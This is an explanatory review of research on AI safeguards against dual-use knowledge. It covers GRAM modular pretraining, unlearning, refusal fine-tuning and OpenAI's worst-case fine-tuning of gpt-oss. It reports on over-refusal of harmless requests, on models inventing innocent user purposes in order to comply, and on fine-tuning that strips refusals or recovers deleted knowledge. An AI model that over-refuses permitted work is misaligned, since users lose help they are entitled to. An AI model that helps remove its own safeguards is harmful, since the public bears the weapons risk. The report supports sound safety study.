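Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, is meant to produce a good model both with and without the sensitive knowledge. It is the work of the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. The original part of the layer, the core, is always on. If *h* is the layer's input, its output is

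$$E_0(h) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where *E*<sub>0</sub> is the core, *E<sub>i</sub>* is the module for subject *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

Let θ<sub>0</sub> stand for all the weights that the subjects share and θ<sub>v</sub> for the virology module's weights. On a batch of virology text, both sets of weights make the prediction, and the updates are

$$\Delta\theta_v = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_v}L, \qquad \Delta\theta_0 = -\eta\,b\,\nabla_{\theta_0}L$$

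where *b* is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. (The optimiser they used also rescales each step.) The full rule depends on the type of text:

| Text | Weights that predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | θ<sub>0</sub>, sometimes with one random module | All those that predict |
| Virology | θ<sub>0</sub> and θ<sub>v</sub> | θ<sub>v</sub> always, θ<sub>0</sub> with probability *p* |
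| Unlabelled | θ<sub>0</sub> and every module | All of them |

Switching on a random module during general training keeps the core's performance steady whichever modules the operator later uses. The method isolates a subject more or less strictly depending on *p*, the probability that the shared weights also learn from a given sensitive text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the shared weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology, but in the experiments *p* was 0.3 or 0.5, so the shared weights learned directly from about a third or a half of the sensitive text. Roland and colleagues accepted this because stricter isolation made the model worse at both general text and the subjects they wanted to keep.

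### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size, on all the text and record how its loss on each subject falls. Another model's compute ratio on a subject is the fraction of the baseline's training at which the baseline had the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means that it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

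To calculate the ratio, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss after *s* steps and read it backwards:

$$L(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad s(L) = (A/L)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

With invented values of *A* = 10, α = 0.12 and *s*<sub>0</sub> = 0, a baseline trained for 10,000 steps has a final loss of 3.31. If a model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 3.52, the baseline reached that level after (10/3.52)<sup>1/0.12</sup> ≈ 6,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.6. A loss only 6% higher therefore corresponds to 40% less training.

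### Children's stories

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics, including alien encounters, their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also tried to recover the deleted topics by fine-tuning each model on 128 stories per topic.

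| Average compute ratio | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With a topic's module deleted, GRAM scored a ratio of 0.77 on that topic, nearly matching the 0.78 of the filtered models, which were never trained on it. The filtered models are the right baseline, rather than zero, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing the ordinary language of children's stories. Given the opening of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound, the model continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was deleted.

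### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code

The second test was closer to real use. It used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialist code. Deleting a subject's GRAM module removed that subject about as well as filtering did, with little loss of general performance. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Producing all five configurations took one training run with GRAM and five with filtering.

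Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeating the text up to 200 times. GRAM again resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did. LoRA on a filtered model did about as well too and is simpler, so this test alone gives little reason to choose GRAM.

GRAM's modules worked together better than LoRA's add-ons. GRAM's training runs had never used all four modules together, yet the model did as well on virology with all of them on as with the virology module alone. Combining LoRA's add-ons made performance worse on every subject. If GRAM's modules combine this well in general, one training run yields all 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues also found that they could turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, the model's performance on the module's subject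 rose smoothly without affecting the rest.

### Unlearning after training

Most unlearning methods run training in reverse, changing the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this makes the model's behaviour unpredictable and may lead to invented answers. Its alternative, MaxEnt, makes the model as uncertain as possible. If the model gives each possible next token *k* the probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

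$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is highest when every token is equally likely. MaxEnt raises *H* on the text to be forgotten while keeping ordinary performance on everything else.

In the story test, MaxEnt lowered the compute ratio on the unwanted topics to 0.84, and 75 steps of fine-tuning brought it back to 0.98. Fine-tuning also reversed most of MaxEnt's effect in the 800-million-parameter model. This is probably because MaxEnt controls only the model's predictions. The model can learn to make flat predictions on virology text while most of its virology knowledge stays in the weights, so fine-tuning has to undo only the flat predictions. Deleting a GRAM module removes most of the knowledge itself, which leaves little for fine-tuning to recover.

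Other unlearning methods have failed in the same way. Shilov and colleagues tested the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, which scrambles the model's internal activations for the unwanted text. The model fully recovered its biology knowledge after 50 steps of fine-tuning, on 13 million tokens. With selective gradient masking, recovery took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, the same as with the broad filter. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) reversed the unlearning of the Harry Potter books in fewer than ten steps. They also found that two common methods damaged knowledge from related articles as fast as they removed the target knowledge.

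*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that a model's answers alone cannot show whether the influence of its training text is gone. A developer that reports a low WMDP score after unlearning should therefore also report the score after fine-tuning.

### Missing labels

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text of a model with 400 million parameters. A filter has to treat unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model learned from half of the sensitive papers, and its compute ratio on the subjects the filter was meant to exclude was 0.85. LoRA did no better. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, and its ratio after deletion was 0.60. Its general performance was slightly lower than the filtered model's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

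Roland and colleagues suggest that the virology module had already learned from labelled papers, so it also absorbed most of what the model learned from unlabelled ones. If that holds at scale, it matters a great deal, because no classifier finds every dangerous document. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in unusual languages or formats. The module may absorb less from documents that look unlike the labelled ones, and Roland and colleagues list such labelling errors as an open question.

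### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third test repeated the comparison at seven sizes, with more training text for the larger models. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both became more effective relative to the baseline as the models got larger. Roland and colleagues think this is because a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has room to learn the details of virology, so it loses more when those details are filtered out of its training text or the module containing them is deleted.

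The larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but this is partly because of how the test was designed. The attack always used about half a million tokens, while the amount of virology in the training text grew with the model. By the paper's figures, the attack text amounted to about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest model, and about 0.2% of that used to train the largest. A real attacker would probably use more text on a larger model. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge, as happens with filtered models.

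The compute ratio can also give a false impression of safety, because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models still predicted text on the removed subjects better than the smaller ones did. How much a model can help an attacker depends on what it retains, however much was removed. A developer could remove a larger share of the virology that each new model would otherwise learn, and still release models that retain more of it every year.

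All these results measure how well a model predicts text. Prediction loss is usually a good guide to ability, but nobody tested whether the GRAM models could answer questions or troubleshoot an experiment. Roland and colleagues also did not turn any of the models into an assistant, and they do not know whether the fine-tuning needed to do so would strengthen or blur the separation between subjects. GRAM has not been used in any production Anthropic model, and the company is "not sure it ever will be". The method would also complicate training pipelines that are already hard to run.

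*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), published in October, begins to address some of these gaps with REX, a method that adapts existing models instead of training new ones. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide each layer into many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *Safin-1.5* (2026) explains that REX copies some experts to make removable ones, weakens the originals, and continues training with rules like those of selective gradient masking. The developer fine-tunes the complete model into an assistant and deletes the removable experts just before delivery. The researchers also tested REX on WMDP, providing evidence beyond prediction loss. Before any further fine-tuning, REX removed about as much of the target knowledge as the strongest unlearning methods.

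### Knowledge that will not separate

None of these methods can separate knowledge that a weapon and a vaccine both depend on, so they face the same objection as filtering, that a narrow filter removes too little and a broad one too much. Cloud and colleagues argued in 2024 that routing could still achieve a better compromise than filtering because it can isolate a narrower set of abilities.

The evidence partly supports this, but the compromise still damages related knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, masking removed more biology than the broad filter and kept more of the related sciences, but the model still lost 38% of the computation spent on those sciences. Removing all of biology is an extreme case, and a narrower target should do less damage. With REX, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions in the general test MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop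 in the score. Roland and colleagues measured GRAM's general performance on web pages, code and papers together, so a loss confined to medicine or cell biology would hardly show.

GRAM's virology module covers virology as a whole, not just the dangerous part, so the operator still has to decide whom to trust with it.

### Working out what is missing

A capable model might be able to reconstruct a deleted subject from the science that remains. Ghosal and colleagues found a simple version of this problem while testing a method that gives each training article its own removable set of neurons. They trained a billion-parameter model this way on about six million Wikipedia articles and, as a check, trained another model without certain articles. The second model still favoured the right answer on some facts that appeared only in the missing articles, presumably because it could infer them from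 the rest. Removing documents or weights will not reliably remove a fact that follows from what a model is allowed to know.

When Roland and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, participants discussed whether it would still be useful once models could derive missing knowledge or learn it from documents in the prompt. One participant argued that it would, because a company that hosts its model can monitor what the model reads, and because working out a subject takes far more computation than recalling it, since the model might first have to read millions of tokens of virology.

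Neither point helps much with open-weight models, which nobody monitors, and computation keeps getting cheaper. The experiments so far cannot show how serious the problem is. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and prediction loss measures how well a model immediately guesses the next token, not what it could work out over many pages of reasoning.

### Deleting modules before an open release

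These methods particularly interest developers of open-weight models, who could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. The idea drew wide attention in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

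Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this in a statement on the company's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but warned that open models could pose a higher risk than closed ones. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests should establish whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. He added that "there may be promising methods" for making open models safer, and gave the modular training research by AE Studio and Anthropic as an example.

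AE Studio has made much stronger claims. Its newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, reports that Judd Rosenblatt, one of GRAM's authors, used a Wall Street Journal piece to propose a national strategy centred on the method. He argued that the United States should build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove the dangerous capabilities before release. The newsletter also says that GRAM held up when attackers tried to train the knowledge back in, but the attackers were the researchers themselves, using half a million tokens per subject on models with at most 5 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as much text against their filtered models. Given how limited the GRAM test was, Amodei's "may" fits the evidence better than AE Studio's claims do.

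## Fine-tuning a model to refuse chosen categories of content

Adding refusals to a finished model takes much less effort than removing knowledge, which developers usually have to plan before pretraining. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made a Llama model substantially safer with a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the fine-tuning examples. When they used too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

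### What the loss rewards

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs each harmful request *x* with a written refusal, made up of the tokens *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and trains the model to reproduce it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

This loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. No term in the formula measures harm. The model learns to imitate refusals to the requests in the examples, and the developer hopes it will refuse similar requests too.

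Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to each request, a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write the loss for one such pair as

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

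where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Each fraction compares the trained model with the base model. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so the loss can fall because the refusal has become more likely, even if the harmful answer has not become any less likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model trained on human or AI judgements scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method doesn't require pre-written refusals, but the model gets no feedback on answers it never produces.

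### Refusal tokens and thresholds

A developer who wants a model to refuse more or less often usually has to change the mix of examples and train it again. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, found a way to adjust refusals after training. They put a special token at the start of every training answer, one kind for refusals and another for ordinary responses. The trained model predicts this token before it writes anything else, and the probability it gives the refuse token serves as a score. The operator chooses a threshold *T* between 0 and 1, and the model starts with the refuse token if

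$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

A lower threshold therefore produces more refusals.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, together with about 10,000 refusals from a dataset called CoCoNot. The refusals cover five categories: requests that treat the model as a person ("humanizing"), questions with no definite answer ("indeterminate"), incomplete requests, requests for things the model cannot do ("unsupported"), and unsafe requests, the only category that concerns misuse. The researchers also added about 1,000 requests that look like ones to refuse but should be answered.

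One version of the model had a separate refuse token for each category. Let *c*\* be the category whose token has the highest probability among the five. If the operator has set a threshold for that category, the model refuses when

$$p(c^* \mid x) > T_{c^*}$$

Otherwise it starts with whichever of the six tokens, including the respond token, is most probable.

Suppose a model assigns a question hypothetical probabilities of 0.70 for the respond token, 0.20 for indeterminate, 0.06 for safety and 0.04 for the other three refusal tokens combined. Without a threshold, the model answers because respond has the highest probability. If the operator sets the indeterminate threshold at 0.1, the model refuses because 0.20 exceeds it. Setting only the safety threshold at 0.1 changes nothing, since safety is not the leading refusal category.

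Jain and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 near-misses. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Training and threshold | Unsafe requests refused | Humanizing requests refused | Indeterminate requests refused | Near-misses refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat only | 55.2% | 69.1% | 38.7% | 1.3% |
| Refusals added | 99.2% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 31.8% |
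| Refusals and near-misses added | 99.2% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, with one refuse token | 99.5% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| One refuse token, *T* = 0.1 | 100% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |
| The same, with category tokens | 99.2% | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Category tokens, *T* = 0.1 for humanizing and indeterminate | 98.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |

Lowering the threshold for two categories raised wanted refusals by five and eight points, and added about one refusal among the 379 near-misses. With a single token for all categories, the same threshold raised unwanted refusals from 13% to 23%. The near-misses in the training data prevented more unwanted refusals than the tokens did, although there was only one near-miss for every ten refusals.

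These results probably slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the value 0.1 by trying nine thresholds on the test questions. They did not adjust the safety threshold, since the model already refused 99% of unsafe requests. For an operator concerned about misuse, the results show that categories can be adjusted separately, but not what drawbacks a lower safety threshold would have.

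The score can't be read as a true probability of refusal, because the refusal rate that the model's scores predicted differed from the actual rate by 27 percentage points on average. An operator therefore has to find a suitable threshold by testing. The opening token also doesn't fully determine the answer, since 46 of the 323 answers that began with the respond token were refusals.

It is also unclear how separate the categories are inside an ordinary model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 kinds of refusal, each with its own direction in the model's activations. Many of these directions differed considerably, but shifting the activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Training with category tokens may give some control over individual categories that ordinary refusal training does not.

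### Refusals before refusal training

The Llama model in the first row of the table refused more than half of the unsafe requests without training on any of CoCoNot's refusals. Some of this tendency to refuse may come from UltraChat, but pretraining probably contributes too.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the pretrained models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it opened with a common phrase such as "I'm sorry", so they may have missed some refusals.

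To find the mechanism, they calculated the average difference between each chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then added that difference to the activations of the pretrained version. The pretrained models then refused over 88% of the harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was less clear. Its pretrained version gave short, blunt refusals or claimed not to understand, while its chat version gave long moral explanations, and the two seemed to rely on partly different mechanisms.

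ChatGPT answers posted online could explain these refusals, except in LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen 2, the successor to the Qwen model in the experiment, had trained on synthetic text and instruction examples. A "pretrained" model may therefore already have had something close to refusal training. In one check, Pythia 12B, whose training text is public, refused 13% of the harmful requests.

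Small changes to the prompt can change a pretrained model's answers a great deal, so the 48% figure might not hold for other prompts. Still, if a chat model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a fair estimate of what refusal training achieved starts from the pretrained model's refusal rate rather than from zero.

### The first few words

Refusal training appears to change mainly how an answer begins, because a pretrained model can already continue a refusal once it is started. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with one of five refusal phrases, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending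 on the phrase. For the pretrained Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and pretrained versions at each position *t* in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_t = \sum_k p_{\text{chat}}(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(k \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{pre}}(k \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

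where *k* runs over all possible next tokens and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the answer so far. The divergence is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, a pattern the researchers call shallow alignment. This helps to explain why a little further fine-tuning can undo refusals.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training methods themselves cause this. People writing examples for supervised fine-tuning do not naturally write an answer that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful passage, so the reward model has little to penalise.

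The mathematics of the loss also suggests that fine-tuning mostly affects the first few words of a refusal. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the training signal for that token's score has size 1 − *p*. For example, if a pretrained model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its answer, the signal is 0.95. If it then gives a later word of the refusal a probability of 0.98, the signal is only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the later probabilities approach 1, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient of either the supervised or the DPO loss. In the Llama models they measured, however, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but it leaves a fair amount of signal in the later tokens. The proof therefore explains why later tokens tend to contribute less,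 but it does not show that learning stops after the first few words.

Several repairs train the model to respond to harmful content partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the refusals harder to defeat. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to go back and replace an unsafe passage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a signal already in the model. The activations at certain positions distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one more clearly as the harmful answer gets longer.

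Other researchers have kept the early decision but tried to make it less fragile. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces part of the problem to training examples that all open with the same words, and finds that varying the openings can spread the learned change across more of the model's activations. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and record a decision before it answers. The trained model differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, and differs most near the decision.

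### Reasoning about a policy

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can do such an assessment at length. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to do this. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then shows the model the relevant part of the company's safety policy with each request, and collects the reasoning and the answer. It discards poor examples, deletes the policy from the prompts, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

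OpenAI found that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But o1 was also more capable and reasoned about every prompt, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the policy training.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried a version of deliberative alignment on six smaller models, using seven reasoning models as teachers. The students learned to reason about safety but still produced some unsafe answers. Many requests that drew an unsafe answer on a single try drew mostly safe ones when the researchers sampled eight answers, so the old behaviour had become less likely but had not disappeared. The unsafe answers were also closer than the safe ones to what the student would have predicted before training. Choosing the answer whose activations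 least resembled the original model's cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests. The students had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to OpenAI's models.

Reasoning also complicates the finding about first words. In the reasoning models that *First Token Matters* (2026) examines, openings such as "Okay" displaced refusal words in the last layers whether or not the model went on to refuse, so the first word of the output is a poor predictor of refusal.

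Training on reasoning can weaken refusals. *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a paper which found that several open-weight models became more compliant after training on ordinary mathematics or code. While reasoning, the models supplied innocent purposes that the user had never mentioned. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data prevented this.

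### Safe completions

A flat refusal suits a request that nobody should answer, but many dual-use questions can be answered safely in general terms but not in detail. Refusal training also makes a model's response depend heavily on how a request sounds. In an example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a more sinister-sounding request for the same information.

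For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore trained the model to judge its own answer instead of the user's intent. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something safer. In reinforcement learning, one score *s* measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

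Helpfulness includes safer alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal. Some invented scores show what the product rewards:

| Answer to a dual-use question | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

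The reward strongly discourages both extremes. But as the third row shows, a sufficiently helpful answer that breaks the policy slightly can still receive a higher reward than one that follows it.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the refusal model's. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though they think the additional failures were mostly minor. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

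OpenAI had also changed its policy on illegal activity. The test used to be whether a user was seeking help with wrongdoing, and is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so some answers that now count as safe would once have been violations. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Because the reviewers did not see the policy, the gain in helpfulness does not seem to depend on OpenAI's new definition of safety.

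### From test prompts to harm

Strong evidence shows that refusal training makes models refuse more of the harmful prompts in a test, and recent models do better still. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around cybersecurity refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that the newer model handled unsafe requests better and refused needlessly less often on requests drawn from real use and from human testers. Outside testers now measure both too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a test of whether refusals hold up under pressure.

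Showing that a model refuses throughout a category is much harder. Jain and colleagues' models refused about 99% of unsafe requests in CoCoNot, whose training and test questions come from the same source. On XSTest, a separate set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, they refused 89% to 91% of the unsafe ones, and the refuse tokens made almost no difference. With the single refuse token switched off, the model still refused 64%, which left many of its refusals outside the operator's control.

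Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse questions outside the chosen category. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse only questions that depend on current information, it began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events to the training data prevented this.

Whether a model refuses can depend on the form of a request as well as its subject. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares how two models with about 8 billion parameters handle WMDP questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, refusal built up gradually when the model had to write an answer, but not when it had to choose a letter. Refusals in conversation also may not carry over to actions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a test in which three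 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled robot arms. In 300 trials of deliberately hazardous tasks, the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

Leading models can have such gaps too. SecureBio found one in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A high refusal rate measures only how a model responds to the kinds of request that testers thought to include.

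None of these experiments measured whether less harm occurs. OpenAI's severity ratings come closest. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, and the graders judged single answers, not what a person could achieve with them.

A large rise in a model's refusal rate can produce a smaller fall in the chance that a determined person gets help. Suppose that a model refuses 91.5% of attempts and that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Someone who makes ten attempts then has a 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or 59%, chance of getting at least one answer. At the older model's 59% refusal rate, the chance would be over 99%. The improvement protects best against people who give up quickly. OpenAI combines refusals with classifiers and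 later detection of misuse, which can catch repeated attempts that refusals alone do not stop.

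## OpenAI's gpt-oss: refusal training and reduced biology data in one open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of text-only, open-weight models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre processor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads at over 3 million a month from one site alone. OpenAI had reduced the biology data used to train the model and had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Before the release, OpenAI tried to defeat these safeguards itself.

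### Filters, halved datasets and refusals

To limit the model's knowledge, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. After pretraining, it used deliberative alignment, as it had for its o-series models, to teach the model to refuse.

The model's refusals were about as reliable as those of o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar ability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model gave no unsafe answers to requests about violent crime in the company's older test. In a harder test resembling real conversations, it avoided unsafe answers 82% of the time on violent crime and 69% on non-violent crime.

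Google and Meta had published refusal rates for their own open-weight models as a guide to possible harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that these rates describe only the model as released. Someone who wants help with a weapon can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and can also train it to be better at the dangerous task. An open-weight model's refusal rate is therefore a fair guide to what ordinary users will get from it, but doesn't show how much help an attacker could get.

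Attackers may not have to do this training themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that altering the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups, but notes that one such group can share its altered copy with everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A pilot study in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails left on the altered open-weight models it tested.

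### The worst-case test

OpenAI played the role of an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It trained gpt-oss further, which reduced the model's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while preserving its general ability. It then trained one copy, equipped with a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release the altered models. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11.

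OpenAI wanted to know whether either copy would reach the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's o3 model was a natural comparison because the company had judged it to be below High and had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High a month before the gpt-oss release.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training | Compared with o3 |
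|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the laboratory or from colleagues | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | About level |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts | Lower |
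| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts | Lower |

In the worst-case study, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card ranks o3 first. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference. On four further tests that SecureBio supplied, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 (a leading Chinese open-weight model) with web browsing.

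Cybersecurity training improved the model very little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model improved by less than the margin of error and stayed slightly behind o3. In five simulated computer networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal a hidden ability. OpenAI attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as giving up too early and mismanaging tools.

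OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High in both subjects. It also concluded that the release would add little to the biological risk from open-weight models, because on most tests another such model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI had not given those other models the same training, and they would probably have scored higher with it, which strengthens the argument.

But OpenAI's baseline changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added two stronger Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out partway through. This lowered the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model was no less useful to an attacker than before. The worst-case study recommends that developers consider absolute risk too, to guard against a "boiling frog" dynamic in which each release adds little risk but the total keeps growing.

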